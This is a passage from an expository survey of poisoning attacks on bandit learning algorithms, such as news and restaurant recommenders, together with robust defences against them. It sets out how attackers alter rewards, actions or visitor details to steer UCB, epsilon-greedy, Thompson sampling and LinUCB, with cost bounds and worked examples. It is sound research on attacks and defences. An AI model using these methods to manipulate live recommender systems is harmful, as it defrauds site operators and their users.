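The learner pulls the rival again only when the bonus 3σ√(log t / n) exceeds this margin, which requires log t > n·e²ⁿ. After one pull, this happens no earlier than about round 1,600, and after two pulls it takes more than 10⁴⁷ rounds. In general, the learner pulls each rival at most about ½·log log T times, so the margin reaches only the order of σ√log T. The attacker doesn't need to plan for a particular T, because the margin grows only when the learner pulls the rival again.

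Zuo compared the costs of the two attacks on UCB over a million rounds, with two arms and a noise level of 0.1:

| Gap between the arms | Attack of Jun and colleagues | Zuo's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 |

The older attack's costs are close to what its bound predicts when the margin equals the noise level, which gives about 126 pulls. With a margin chosen for a million rounds, its costs would have been much lower. The table therefore shows what an attacker gains if he doesn't know how long the site will run, and overstates the gain for one who does.

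Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can do much better. Consider the last round in which the learner pulls the target. The rival's average plus its bonus must then be below the target's. If the learner has pulled the rival N times, the attacker must have subtracted roughly

N · gap + (a constant) · σ√(N log T)

in total. This is smallest when N is 1, which is why a good attack keeps the number of pulls so low. For two arms and a large T, an attacker who spends less than about

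gap + 0.22σ√log T

will probably fail. With probability 0.9, the learner still pulls the better arm in more than one round in 26. For a gap of 1, a noise level of 0.1 and a million rounds, the limit is about 1.08, a little under half of what Zuo's attack spent.

Attacking epsilon-greedy requires more total change to the rewards in the long run. The algorithm keeps pulling the better arm at random, however bad that arm looks, and the attacker has to cancel the genuine rewards from those pulls. Zuo proved that this requires a total change proportional to the gap times log T, so the 2018 attack on epsilon-greedy was already close to optimal.

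An earlier version, Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), suggested that UCB might be easier to exploit than learners that choose at random. The final version includes an attack on Thompson sampling that counts against this idea. Thompson sampling draws a random number for each arm from a distribution that is centred on the arm's average reward and narrows with each pull. It then pulls the arm with the highest number. Attacking it also requires a total change to the rewards of only about √log T. Its random choices offer little protection because, unlike epsilon-greedy's random exploration, they depend on the recorded averages. An attacker who lowers an arm's average far enough therefore makes Thompson sampling very unlikely to pull that arm.

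### Unlimited changes and constant access

Critics question whether a real attacker could carry out this attack. In the table for article A, the first recorded reward was −0.205, but the reward is the share of an article that a visitor reads, which can't be negative. A site that checked its records would reject that value. Jun and colleagues acknowledged that they had put no limit on the size of the changes, and that bounded rewards would need a new analysis.

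The limit changes the least tampering an attack needs. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, studied a standard version of UCB whose recorded rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Two arms' average rewards can then differ by at most 1, while the bonus for an arm that is not pulled keeps growing until it makes up any such difference. They proved that, once the number of rounds, T, is large enough, the learner pulls every arm at least log(T/2) times, whatever rewards it receives. For a million rounds, that is at least 14 pulls, compared with at most two in Zuo's simulations.

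An attacker who can change rewards only within this range must therefore make changes totaling at least the order of log T, and cannot match Zuo's √log T. But log T is still very small, and a crude attack achieves it by replacing every reward from a rival arm with 0, which is a legitimate value. The attack needs no estimates and works against any learner with regret of order log T, as long as the target arm's mean reward is above 0, though the total change required grows as that mean approaches 0.

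The second doubtful assumption is that the attacker has access in every round. He alters only a few rewards, but he needs constant access because he can't predict when epsilon-greedy will try the rival arm. Suppose he misses the fifth showing of article A in the table, and the learner records a genuine reward of 0.60. A's recorded average rises from 0.381 to 0.425, above B's 0.40. The learner goes back to showing A, and every further genuine reward strengthens A's lead. The attacker can lower A's average again when he returns, but he has to outweigh all the genuine rewards recorded while he was away.

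*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that recommends restaurants. Someone who wants to promote one restaurant can't rewrite every real customer's feedback, but he can open fake accounts and post reviews. Zeng and colleagues point out that in one respect he is less restricted than the attacker in the 2018 model, who can alter only the reward of the arm that the learner has just pulled. A fake customer can review any restaurant at any time.

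## The same manipulation against a stored dataset and a live bandit, 2018 to 2019

The attacks on epsilon-greedy and UCB change each reward as it arrives. But many systems collect feedback for hours before updating the learner all at once, so an attacker can also wait and change the stored rewards together. This is very close to poisoning a supervised learner, which trains on examples with known answers. Comparing the stored and live attacks shows why the live attack needs so little total change to the rewards.

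### Changing a news site's log overnight

Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, considered a news site that updates its recommendations at night. The site runs a contextual bandit, which takes the visitor's details into account. A list of numbers x describes each visitor. For every article a, the site fits a separate ridge regression to the visitors who saw that article:

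θ_a = (X_aᵀX_a + λI)⁻¹ X_aᵀy_a.

X_a holds the details of those visitors, y_a holds their rewards, and λ sets the penalty on large coefficients. The site then shows the article with the highest value of

x·θ_a + α_a·w_a(x).

The first term is the predicted reward. The second is an uncertainty bonus, as in UCB, and w_a(x) is large when few similar visitors have seen the article.

The attacker wants visitors with details x* to see article B. He looks for the changes Δ to the stored rewards that have the smallest sum of squares and satisfy, for every other article a,

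x*·θ_B + α_B·w_B(x*) ≥ x*·θ_a + α_a·w_a(x*) + ε.

Here ε is a small margin, and the site now computes each θ_a from the altered rewards y_a + Δ_a.

This is training-set poisoning, because the regressions are ordinary supervised learners and changing a reward is the same as changing a label. Only the last step, in which the site compares the predictions and picks an article, comes from bandits. The attacker faces the same two-level problem as with other batch learners, but here it is easy to solve. Each θ_a is a fixed matrix times the rewards, and the bonus doesn't depend on the rewards, so the condition is linear in the attacker's changes and a standard solver finds the best attack.

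The attack can fail only for visitors whose details have nothing in common (a zero inner product) with those of anyone who saw B or some rival article. The site then predicts zero reward for both articles whatever the rewards are, so the attacker can't help B if the rival's bonus is larger. A longer log usually leaves fewer such visitors, so collecting more data doesn't protect against the attack.

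### How many clicks it takes

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on real clicks from Yahoo's front page, recorded one morning in May 2009 when the site was choosing among 20 articles. The log contained 8,000 visits. A reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so the attacker could only add or remove clicks. The researchers picked three types of visitor and, for each type, made the article with the lowest value the target. All three attacks worked:

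| Type of visitor targeted | Visits of this type in the test data | Rewards changed, out of 8,000 | Test visits for which the site's choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 5,508 | 82 | 53.9% |
| In between | 106 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Rarest | 1 | 19 | 50.4% |

In each case the attacker only added clicks to the target article. Raising the target's rewards takes many added clicks against a live learner, but a stored log has a fixed number of records for the target.

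Most of the 8,000 visits ended without a click, so 82 changed rewards is a large number relative to the real clicks. Ma and colleagues report an "effort ratio" of 0.572, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes divided by the same quantity for the original rewards. This implies that the log contained only about 250 real clicks. If the 20 articles had equal shares of the visits, each had about 400 showings and 12 or 13 clicks, and the attack raised the target's click rate from about 3% to 24%. An operator who looked at click rates by article would probably notice the change.

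In a simulation with five arms and 1,000 records, all 100 attacks succeeded, with a median effort ratio of 0.26. The ratio measures the size of the changes relative to the rewards, not the number of records changed. Changing every reward by 26% of its size gives 0.26, and so does changing 7% of equally large rewards by their full size. Ma and colleagues nevertheless interpret the result as meaning that the attacker has to manipulate about 26% of the rewards.

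### The same attack on plain averages

If the site described every visitor by the single number 1, ridge regression would return almost exactly the article's average reward, and the condition above would compare averages and bonuses. Liu and Shroff studied this case, the ordinary bandit without visitor details. Their attacker also minimises the sum of squared changes to a stored log, and he wants the learner to pull the target arm B in the next round with high probability. The condition depends on the learner:

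| Learner | Condition on the altered log | Effort ratio in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | average of B ≥ average of a + ξ, for every rival a | Below 10% |
| UCB | average of B + bonus of B ≥ average of a + bonus of a + ξ, for every rival a | Below 2% |
| Thompson sampling | The probabilities that each rival's random draw beats B's add up to at most δ | Below 5% |

Here ξ is a small margin and δ is the risk of failure the attacker accepts. The first two conditions are linear in the changes, and the attacker can always satisfy them by shifting all of an arm's rewards. The third is harder to handle, but it gives a convex problem once every rival's average is below B's. All the attacks succeeded in 1,000 trials with five arms and logs of 1,000 rounds.

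These effort ratios are much lower than the 0.26 in Ma and colleagues' simulation, probably largely because the logs were generated differently. Ma and colleagues generated theirs by choosing arms at random with a mild preference for high rewards, so every arm had plenty of records. In Liu and Shroff's experiments, the bandit under attack generated the log. An epsilon-greedy learner that explores with probability 1/t tries each inferior arm only two or three times in 1,000 rounds, so the attacker can raise those few rewards and leave the best arm's roughly 990 records unchanged. If the best arm has a mean of 0.8 and the target a mean of 0, raising two rewards by 0.8 each gives an effort ratio of about 5%.

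An attack on UCB takes even less manipulation because UCB always pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. This keeps the arms' bounds close together, so a small change puts the target arm first.

The guarantee covers only the next round, or the period until the next update if the learner keeps its policy fixed between updates. After that, the target's genuine rewards enter the log and gradually dilute its false advantage. Zeng and colleagues note the same effect for fake records that an attacker adds before launch.

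### One example, three learners

Suppose article A has a mean reward of 0.6 and article B has 0.5, and the attacker wants the site to choose B. To keep the arithmetic simple, each article returns exactly its mean reward every time it is shown. The attack cost is the total size of all changes to rewards.

A batch learner has a log with 50,000 rewards for each of two articles, A and B, and picks the article with the higher average. A's average is 0.1 higher, so to make the learner pick B, the attacker has to change the rewards by a total of more than 50,000 × 0.1 = 5,000. He can lower A's rewards, raise B's, or do some of each.

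A full-information learner sees the rewards of both articles in each of 100,000 rounds and picks the one with the higher average so far. By the end it has seen 100,000 rewards for A, and the attacker has had to change rewards by a total of more than 10,000 to keep A's average below B's.

An epsilon-greedy bandit learner that explores with probability 1/t in round t makes about 12 random choices in 100,000 rounds, and about 6 of them fall on A. The attacker lowers each of those 6 rewards by 0.15. A's recorded average is then 0.45, below B's 0.5, so the learner picks A only at random. The total change is about 6 × 0.15 = 0.9.

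Over ten million rounds, the attack cost would rise to more than 1,000,000 for the full-information learner but only to about 1.3 for the bandit learner.

The example makes the attack easier by ignoring noise and assuming that the attacker knows both means and sees every choice. The live attacks of Jun and colleagues work despite noise and unknown means, but they also require the attacker to see every choice.

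### Order alone does not make the attack cheap

The full-information learner also learns one round at a time, and an attacker can watch it and respond. He can make it prefer B early on, but the learner keeps seeing A's real rewards whether or not it picks A. To keep B ahead after n rounds, he must have changed the rewards by a total of more than 0.1 × n, regardless of the order of the changes.

Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, proved that this holds for a well-designed full-information learner too. They measured corruption by taking the largest change to any one reward in each round and adding these up to a total C. If the learner knows the gap Δ between the best option and the next best, its expected regret with N options is at most

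4·log N/Δ + 4C,

however many rounds it plays. For articles A and B, this is about 28 + 4C. Choosing B in all 100,000 rounds means a regret of 10,000, so the attacker needs a C of at least about 2,500, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Amir and colleagues also found that design matters. A closely related algorithm performs almost as well on clean data, but its regret under corruption can be on the order of C/Δ, ten times as large when the gap is 0.1.

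*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) describes all these attacks as control problems, which makes the difference between them precise. Poisoning a batch learner takes a single step, in which the attacker supplies the whole training set and the learner returns a model. In the item-by-item attacks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the next item comes from the same distribution whatever the current model is. Against a bandit learner, the state the attacker steers includes how often the learner has pulled each arm, each arm's average reward and the current choice. Changing a reward therefore also affects which arm's reward the learner sees next.

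In the example, the attacker changes only the rewards recorded for A, and the total change stays small because the learner soon chooses A only rarely. If the learner explored in 10% of rounds throughout, it would record about 5,000 rewards for A, and the changes would total at least 500. If it chose at random in every round, it would record about 50,000, and the changes would total more than 5,000, as for the stored log.

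An attacker who arrives late gains little this way. After 100,000 honest rounds, the epsilon-greedy learner has almost 100,000 genuine rewards for A. Even if the attacker changes every further reward for A to 0, A must be shown about 20,000 more times before its average falls to 0.5, for a total change of 12,000. He could instead raise the six or so stored rewards for B by 0.15 each, a total change of only 0.9, which lifts B's average to 0.65. But after B is shown four more times with genuine rewards, its average falls to 0.59, and the learner goes back to A.

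The attacker also needs to see which article the learner has chosen. If he had to fix his changes in advance, as in the corruption model, he would have to lower A's reward by 0.15 in all 100,000 rounds to cover every round in which the learner might try A. The changes would total 15,000, of which only about 0.9 would reach the learner. Liu and Shroff point out that this difference leads to opposite results, since robust bandit algorithms exist for the corruption model.

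### The attacks compared point by point

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal, whether he alters labels, what he knows and how the model trains. The table uses similar headings and adds detection and cost:

| | Training set of a supervised learner | Stored log of a bandit | Live bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | More errors overall, one chosen error, or a backdoor | The target arm until the next update | The target arm in nearly every round |
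| Channel | Web pages, user reports or stored records | Write access to stored rewards | Access to rewards on their way to the learner, in every round |
| Knowledge | The training data and learning method, or good substitutes | The whole log and the learner's rule | Each choice and genuine reward, but not the means |
| Detection | Tests on clean data reveal general damage but often miss a backdoor | The site's choices may change for many other visitors | The learner has almost no genuine data on the better arm |
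| Cost | From one record to a large share of the data | 9 to 82 of 8,000 rewards in the Yahoo test | A summed change that grows like log T or more slowly |

How an attacker gains access can matter more than how much they have to change. Anyone can publish a web page, while the attacks on bandits in the table require access to the site's own systems. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that it linked to. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 of 400 million images.

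The costs in the table are also in different units. In the Yahoo log, however, every change is exactly 1, so the number of changed records equals the sum of the changes.

For a supervised learner, the usual test on clean data sometimes exposes even a backdoor. When Khan and Abusaqer put their trigger on 20% of the clothing images, the accuracy of a linear support vector machine fell by 3.3 percentage points. The operator of a bandit with a poisoned log can compare the site's choices before and after an update. In the Yahoo test, two of the three attacks changed the choice for about half of all visits. But in simulations by Ma and colleagues, the median share of visitors affected by this side effect fell from 43.5% to 3.5% as the number of details describing each visitor grew. An operator with many details about each visitor may therefore see little sign of an attack.

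A live bandit is harder to check because its own records support its choices. In the example, the site has nearly 100,000 genuine rewards for B and about six false ones for A. The loss may also go unnoticed. Zhu points out that the target need not be the worst arm, and here the average reward falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. The operator could discover the attack by showing A to a random sample of visitors and recording the results through a channel that the attacker can't reach.

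Bandits aren't always easier to poison than supervised learners. A supervised learner is also easy to mislead where it has little genuine data, as with rare words in SpamBayes or made-up trigger phrases in language models. In those cases the attacker had to find or invent the gap in the data, whereas a live bandit learner creates one when it stops choosing an arm that looks bad.

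## What a robust bandit algorithm can guarantee, from 2018

An attacker can steer standard bandit learners such as UCB with very little total change to their rewards. Since 2018, researchers have designed algorithms that keep regret low when some of the recorded rewards are false, and have proved how much false data any such algorithm can tolerate. These results differ greatly between the corruption model, where the adversary fixes his changes before he sees the learner's choice, and the attack model, where he sees the choice first. A guarantee for the corruption model doesn't cover the attacks on UCB and epsilon-greedy, because in those the attacker sees the choice first. Regret here counts only real rewards, so a fake click doesn't reduce it.

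### Wider confidence intervals

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the corruption model, motivated by click fraud. A bot might keep running searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never click on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular. In each round, the learner sets a probability for each arm. The adversary sees these probabilities and every arm's genuine reward, and can replace any reward with another value between 0 and 1. The learner draws an arm only after this. The corruption level C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any one arm's reward in that round.

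Lykouris and colleagues started from active arm elimination, a close relative of UCB. The learner pulls the remaining arms in turn and keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average. When an arm's whole interval lies below another arm's, the learner drops it for good. An adversary can make the learner drop the best arm by corrupting on the order of log T early rounds.

The simplest fix is to widen the confidence intervals. If rewards are falsely changed by a total of C, the average of N rewards moves by at most C/N, so a learner that adds C/N to each side of the interval is very unlikely to drop the best arm. But the operator has to know an upper limit on C, and the wider intervals slow learning even when nobody interferes.

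### Protection by random choice

To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the elimination algorithm. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. Suppose C is 1,000 and the adversary changes 1,000 rewards by a full point each. He can't tell in advance which rounds will use the slow copy, so on average only one of his changes reaches it. With 99% probability, the corruption in the slow copy stays below 8 points, however large C is, so the slow copy needs only slightly wider intervals. When it drops an arm, the fast copy has to drop that arm too.

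If the corruption level C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies of itself, called layers, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). In a million rounds there are about 20 layers, and layer 10 gets one round in 1,024, so it is slow enough to tolerate a corruption level of about 1,000. Faster layers may drop the wrong arm, but slower ones eventually correct them. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) extends the layers to a continuous range of options, such as all possible prices.

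The protection comes entirely from the random draw, so a learner with predictable choices, such as UCB, is no safer under the corruption model than under the attack model.

The layered learner pays heavily for its robustness, because fast layers can keep pulling an inferior arm until a slow one drops it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most of the order of the sum, over the inferior arms, of

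(K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T) · log(KT/δ) / Δ.

For articles A and B, with a gap of 0.2, a million rounds, C = 100 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 308,000 even if the hidden constant is only 1. That is more than the 200,000 the site would lose by showing the wrong article every time.

### From multiplying to adding

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the product of C and the ordinary regret with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm. It divides time into epochs that normally grow about fourfold, and estimates each arm's gap using data from the previous epoch alone. It then pulls each arm about λ/(estimated gap)² times, in random order, where λ is a constant set in advance. An arm that looks 0.5 worse than the best still gets 1/25 as many pulls as one that looks 0.1 worse. Because every arm is pulled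 in every epoch, a good arm that the adversary has made look bad can recover.

Its regret is at most of the order of

K·C + (sum over inferior arms of log T / Δ) · log((K/δ)·log T).

With the same numbers and a constant of 1, this is about 640. The real constants are much larger. With the paper's settings, the first epoch lasts about 18,000 rounds, during which the learner shows both articles equally often and loses about 1,800. These settings are there to make the proof work, and a practical version would probably use smaller ones.

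Gupta and colleagues also showed that BARBAR's regret can reach K·C. Suppose visitors read one of ten articles completely and ignore the other nine. The adversary makes the good article look worthless throughout an epoch of C rounds. All ten now look the same, so in the next epoch the learner shows each of them about C times, and the site loses about 9C. Gupta and colleagues left open whether another algorithm could avoid the factor K without extra assumptions.

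Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, removed it by fixing the length of every epoch in advance. Each epoch is between 4 and 4⅔ times as long as the one before, whatever rewards arrive, and the arm that looked best gets all the rounds not needed for testing the others. The adversary can no longer lengthen the next epoch by spoiling the current one. The regret is then of the order of

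C + (sum over inferior arms of log T · log(KT) / Δ),

plus a term that doesn't grow with T. Other methods had already reached this dependence on C, but they solve an optimisation problem in every round. The new algorithm is cheaper to run and also has a version for learners that update in batches, like the news site that processes its log overnight. In that version the corruption does more damage, and the damage grows as updates become rarer.

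No algorithm can guarantee regret much lower than C, the total amount of corruption. If the adversary makes two arms with a gap of 1 look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess which is better, and it loses about C/2 over those rounds.

### When the attacker sees the choice

Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds and the learner shows article A in a random 1% of them. In the corruption model, an adversary with a budget of 50 might lower A's reward by 0.5 in 100 rounds, but must choose those rounds without knowing when the learner will pick A. The learner picks A in only about one of them, so A's average over its 100 showings falls by about 0.005. In the attack model, the learner can still choose at random, but the adversary can wait until it picks A before lowering the reward. All 100 changes then reach the learner, and A's average falls by 0.5.

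Widening the intervals still works, because a total change of C can't move an average by more than C/N, whenever the attacker makes it. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the learner knows the budget C and uses the radius

√(log(2KT/δ) / N) + C/N

on each side of an arm's average. Here C counts only changes to rewards that the learner receives. For one of two articles, with a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the radius is:

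| Times shown (N) | Radius with C = 0 | Radius with C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.427 | 1.427 |
| 1,000 | 0.135 | 0.235 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.053 |

After 100 showings, the attacker could have falsified every reward, so the interval is wider than the whole range of possible rewards. After 10,000 showings, his budget adds little to the interval's width.

If the learner shows A and B equally often and their averages differ by exactly 0.2, it drops B once the radius is below 0.1. That takes about 1,820 showings of each article with C = 0 and 3,540 with C = 100. If the attacker spends his whole budget on lowering A's rewards, it takes about 4,300 showings of each, and the site loses about 860. An attacker with the same budget could make an unprotected UCB learner show B in nearly every round, and the site would lose almost 200,000.

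The extra regret is on the order of K·C. The algorithm keeps pulling an inferior arm with gap Δ until C/N is small compared with Δ, which takes about C/Δ extra pulls. Each extra pull adds Δ to the regret, so each inferior arm adds about C.

Wang and colleagues proved matching lower bounds, and an example shows why the factor K is unavoidable here. Suppose there are ten articles, one with a reward of 1 and nine with a reward of 0, and the attacker's budget is 100. He changes the good article's reward to 0 the first 100 times the learner shows it, so the learner gets only zeros until it shows that article for the 101st time. If the good article is equally likely to be any of the ten, the learner wastes about 450 rounds on the others on average, whatever order it tries them in. In the corruption model, the adversary would have to hide the good article's reward in every round, including those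 in which the learner picks another article, so his budget would run out after 100 rounds.

### Not knowing the budget

Few operators know an attacker's budget, meaning how much the attacker can change. The learner in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) therefore assumes a large budget in the early epochs, when each arm has few rewards, and lowers the assumed budget as the epochs get longer. If the assumed budget is too low, the learner may drop the best arm, but for budgets that the guarantee covers, the best remaining arm is still good enough to limit regret.

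For ordinary arms, Wang and colleagues obtained regret of the order of √(KT) + K·C², up to logarithmic factors. The table compares what an adversary can add to the regret in each setting. It assumes two arms and a million rounds, and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Setting | Added regret | With C = 100 | No guarantee from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption model, budget known or unknown | C | 100 | C = 1,000,000 |
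| Attack model, budget known | K·C | 200 | C = 500,000 |
| Attack model, budget unknown | K·C² | 20,000 | C = 700 |

### Why a better learner is cheaper to attack

The square in the last row comes from requiring the learner to perform well when there is no attack. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that if a learner guarantees regret of at most R without an attack, then on some problem an attacker with a budget of 2R can make its regret grow in proportion to T. The result holds for any R up to T/16.

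A good learner soon stops checking arms that look bad. Suppose article A always gives a reward of 0.5, and the learner guarantees regret of at most 500 over a million rounds.

1. If B's reward is 0, each showing of B costs 0.5, so the learner shows B at most 1,000 times.
2. Now suppose that B's reward is really 1. Whenever the learner shows B, the attacker subtracts 1.
3. The learner receives the same data as in the first case and again shows B at most 1,000 times. The attacker spends at most 1,000.
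4. In the other 999,000 rounds or more, the site loses 0.5 each time, for a total of about 500,000.

A learner with lower clean regret would show B even less often, so the attack would need a smaller budget. If its clean regret is on the order of log T, a budget of that order is enough. If it is on the order of √T, the attacker needs about √T, or 1,000 in a million rounds. A learner that accepts clean regret of T^(3/4), about 32,000 over the same million rounds, could in principle withstand budgets up to roughly that size.

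This also explains the K·C² term. When clean regret is about √T, a budget of about √T must be able to cause regret of order T, the square of the budget. A learner that knows C still faces the trade-off, because its wider intervals raise its regret even without an attack. An operator who sets C is therefore choosing how much extra regret to accept in exchange for protection. In the example with A and B, allowing for C = 100 nearly doubled the number of times the learner showed B, before any attack.

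Zuo proposed two defences with a different goal: a competitive ratio arbitrarily close to 1. This ratio is the learner's total reward divided by what the best arm would have earned. A ratio of 0.99 allows the learner to earn 1% less than the best arm in every round, so its regret can still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Visitors and articles with features

In a linear bandit, a list x of d numbers describes each option, and the option's expected reward is x·θ. The learner has to estimate θ, so one false reward affects its predictions for many options.

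Bogunovic and colleagues studied a learner that chooses from a fixed set of options while an attacker sees each choice. If the learner knows the attacker's budget C, its regret is of order √(dT) + d^(3/2)·C, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension of the options' feature vectors and T is the number of rounds. If it doesn't know the budget, the bound gains a term of order C². In each epoch, the learner plays every option selected for testing a minimum number of times and averages that option's rewards, so a few false rewards can't dominate the average.

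On a news site, the options change with every visitor. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, handled this case by giving less weight to rewards from unfamiliar combinations of visitor and article. The learner fits a weighted ridge regression in which each record has the weight

w = min(1, α/u).

Here u measures how uncertain the learner was about that combination, as in UCB's bonus, and α is a threshold. If α is 0.1, a record with u = 0.05 gets full weight (w = 1), and one with u = 0.5 gets one fifth (w = 0.2). A false reward of size c can shift the estimate by at most about c·w·u, measured relative to the learner's uncertainty, and w·u is never more than α. An attack whose false rewards total C can therefore shift the estimate by at most about α·C. The learner sets α in proportion to 1/C, which keeps this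 shift no larger than the error from ordinary noise.

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is on the order of d√T + d·C, compared with d√T + d·C·√T for earlier efficient methods. With ten features (d = 10), a million rounds (T = 1,000,000) and C = 100, the term due to the attack falls from 1,000,000 to 1,000. The earlier bound guarantees nothing in this case, because that term is as large as the number of rounds.

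He and colleagues also extended the trade-off between robustness and clean regret to problems with d features. A learner with clean regret R can fail when the attacker's budget is on the order of R/d, and their algorithm withstands budgets up to about that size. With more features, a smaller budget can therefore defeat a learner with the same clean regret.

An experiment in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) shows the trade-off in practice. A robust algorithm that didn't know C did worse than two ordinary ones when there was no corruption, but beat them by a large margin in the tests with C of 180 or more.

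Bogunovic and colleagues proved that if the visitors' details vary enough, a simple greedy learner, which always picks the option with the highest predicted reward, is robust without any special defence and without knowing C. Different visitors lead it to different choices, so it keeps collecting information about every feature without deliberate exploration.

### Algorithms for adversarial rewards

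Exp3's guarantee covers only the recorded rewards, and *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* describes how an attacker can use that guarantee against the learner. The attacker replaces every reward from any arm other than the target with the worst possible value, a crude method that also works on UCB.

Suppose article B, the target, always returns 0.4 and article A always returns 0.6. The attacker makes A always appear to return 0, so each showing of A adds 0.4 to the regret measured on the altered records. Exp3's regret bound is about 3,100 for a million rounds, so on average the learner shows A at most about 7,700 times and the attacker changes the rewards by a total of at most about 4,600. That total is far more than an attack on UCB requires, but the attacker alters less than 1% of the rewards.

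The same attack works on any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T, and the attacker needs to know only the growth rate. If the target sometimes has the worst possible reward, the attacker also has to raise its rewards slightly. In that case, for a learner with regret of order √T, the total change is at most of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 in a million rounds. In experiments, the attack also worked on a version of Exp3 designed to be robust.

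Low regret doesn't always stop an attacker from getting what he wants. If two products are equally popular, a shop loses nothing by always recommending the same one. The seller of that product can gain a great deal by getting the algorithm to favor it, without increasing the shop's regret.

### Checking rewards against the truth

All these limits apply to a learner that has only the recorded rewards. Rangi and colleagues let the learner check some rewards, through a secure channel or an audit that reveals the true reward. Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, checks every reward in an initial testing phase. Once it has identified the best arm with probability at least 1 − 1/T, it plays only that arm and ignores all further rewards, so changing them doesn't affect its choices.

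The expected number of checks is of the order of

the sum, over inferior arms, of log T / Δ².

For articles A and B, this expression is about 345 in a million rounds and 403 in ten million, before multiplying by a constant. The regret is of order log T/Δ for each inferior arm, the same as without an attack, even if the attacker changes every unchecked reward. Secure-ETC has a small chance of testing until the end, so Rangi and colleagues also designed a version of UCB that mixes checking with normal operation and has guarantees of the same order. They proved that no algorithm can keep regret at order log T with substantially fewer than log T checks.

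The number of checks depends on how close the arms are, not on how much the attacker changes. If the gap can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of checks is enough. With K arms, T rounds, at most B checks and an attacker who can change everything else, regret on the hardest problems is at least of the order of T·√(K/B). For two arms, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, that is about 14,000, because the checks can't reliably detect a gap of about 0.014.

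Checks also help against an adversary with a limited budget. In the corruption model, Rangi and colleagues combined B checks with BARBAR. Ignoring the number of arms and logarithmic factors, this limits regret over T rounds to the order of C or T/√B, whichever is smaller. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, the bound stops growing once C reaches about 10,000. They left open whether a limited number of checks can help as much in the attack model when C is unknown.

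Jun and colleagues imagined an attacker who changes rewards on their way to the learner, and a secure channel prevents that. It doesn't help against fake customers, whose ratings are already false when they reach the site. To check those ratings, the operator would have to find out what real customers think, perhaps by surveying people whose identity is known. A few hundred such checks could be expensive.

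## Bandit attackers with realistic limits, from 2020

The attackers who steered UCB and epsilon-greedy in 2018 saw every choice the learner made and could change any reward by any amount. Few real attackers have that much power. Since 2020, researchers have studied attackers who can't change the rewards, can't observe the learner, have to avoid detection, or can only add fake customers. Most of these attackers can still steer a standard learner, but some have to interfere far more to do it, and in a few cases no attack can succeed with only a little interference.

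### Changing the action or the visitor's details

In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) considered an attacker who intercepts the learner's choice before it reaches the site. The learner picks article A, the attacker has the site show article C instead, and the learner records C's reward under A's name. Every recorded reward is a genuine reward from some article, so checking for impossible values would not reveal the attack.

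Suppose articles A, B and C have mean rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the attacker's target is B. He replaces every choice of A with C, so A appears to have a mean of 0.3 and the learner settles on B. An attacker who doesn't know the means estimates them from the rewards he sees, and swaps in the article whose mean could plausibly be the lowest. Against UCB, the number of swapped choices is of order log T.

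The attack needs an article that is worse than the target. If B were the worst of the three, no swap could make A look worse than B. Liu and Lai proved that in that case an attacker who can make only about log T swaps can't keep UCB's pulls of the other arms to order log T. They also designed a version of UCB with a larger bonus, for an operator who knows the maximum number of swaps. Its regret is of the order of that maximum or log T, whichever is larger.

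In a contextual bandit, the attacker can alter the visitor's details instead. In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Garcelon, Roziere and colleagues (2020) showed that this works against LinUCB, a contextual version of UCB. The attacker can make LinUCB choose from his preferred arms in almost every round, while the total change he makes grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If he can alter the details of only one type of visitor, the attack succeeds only under certain conditions.

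In *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Telikani and Gandomi (2026) gave the attacker less information. He sees the visitors' details and the learner's choices, but not the rewards or the inside of the model. He trains a substitute model to imitate the learner and retrains it as the learner changes. He then uses projected gradient descent on the substitute to find a small change to the details, and his own bandit algorithm to choose how to weigh success against stealth. On data from the review site Yelp, the attack succeeded 66% to 79% of the time against three ordinary learners, and 53% and 58% of the time against two robust ones.

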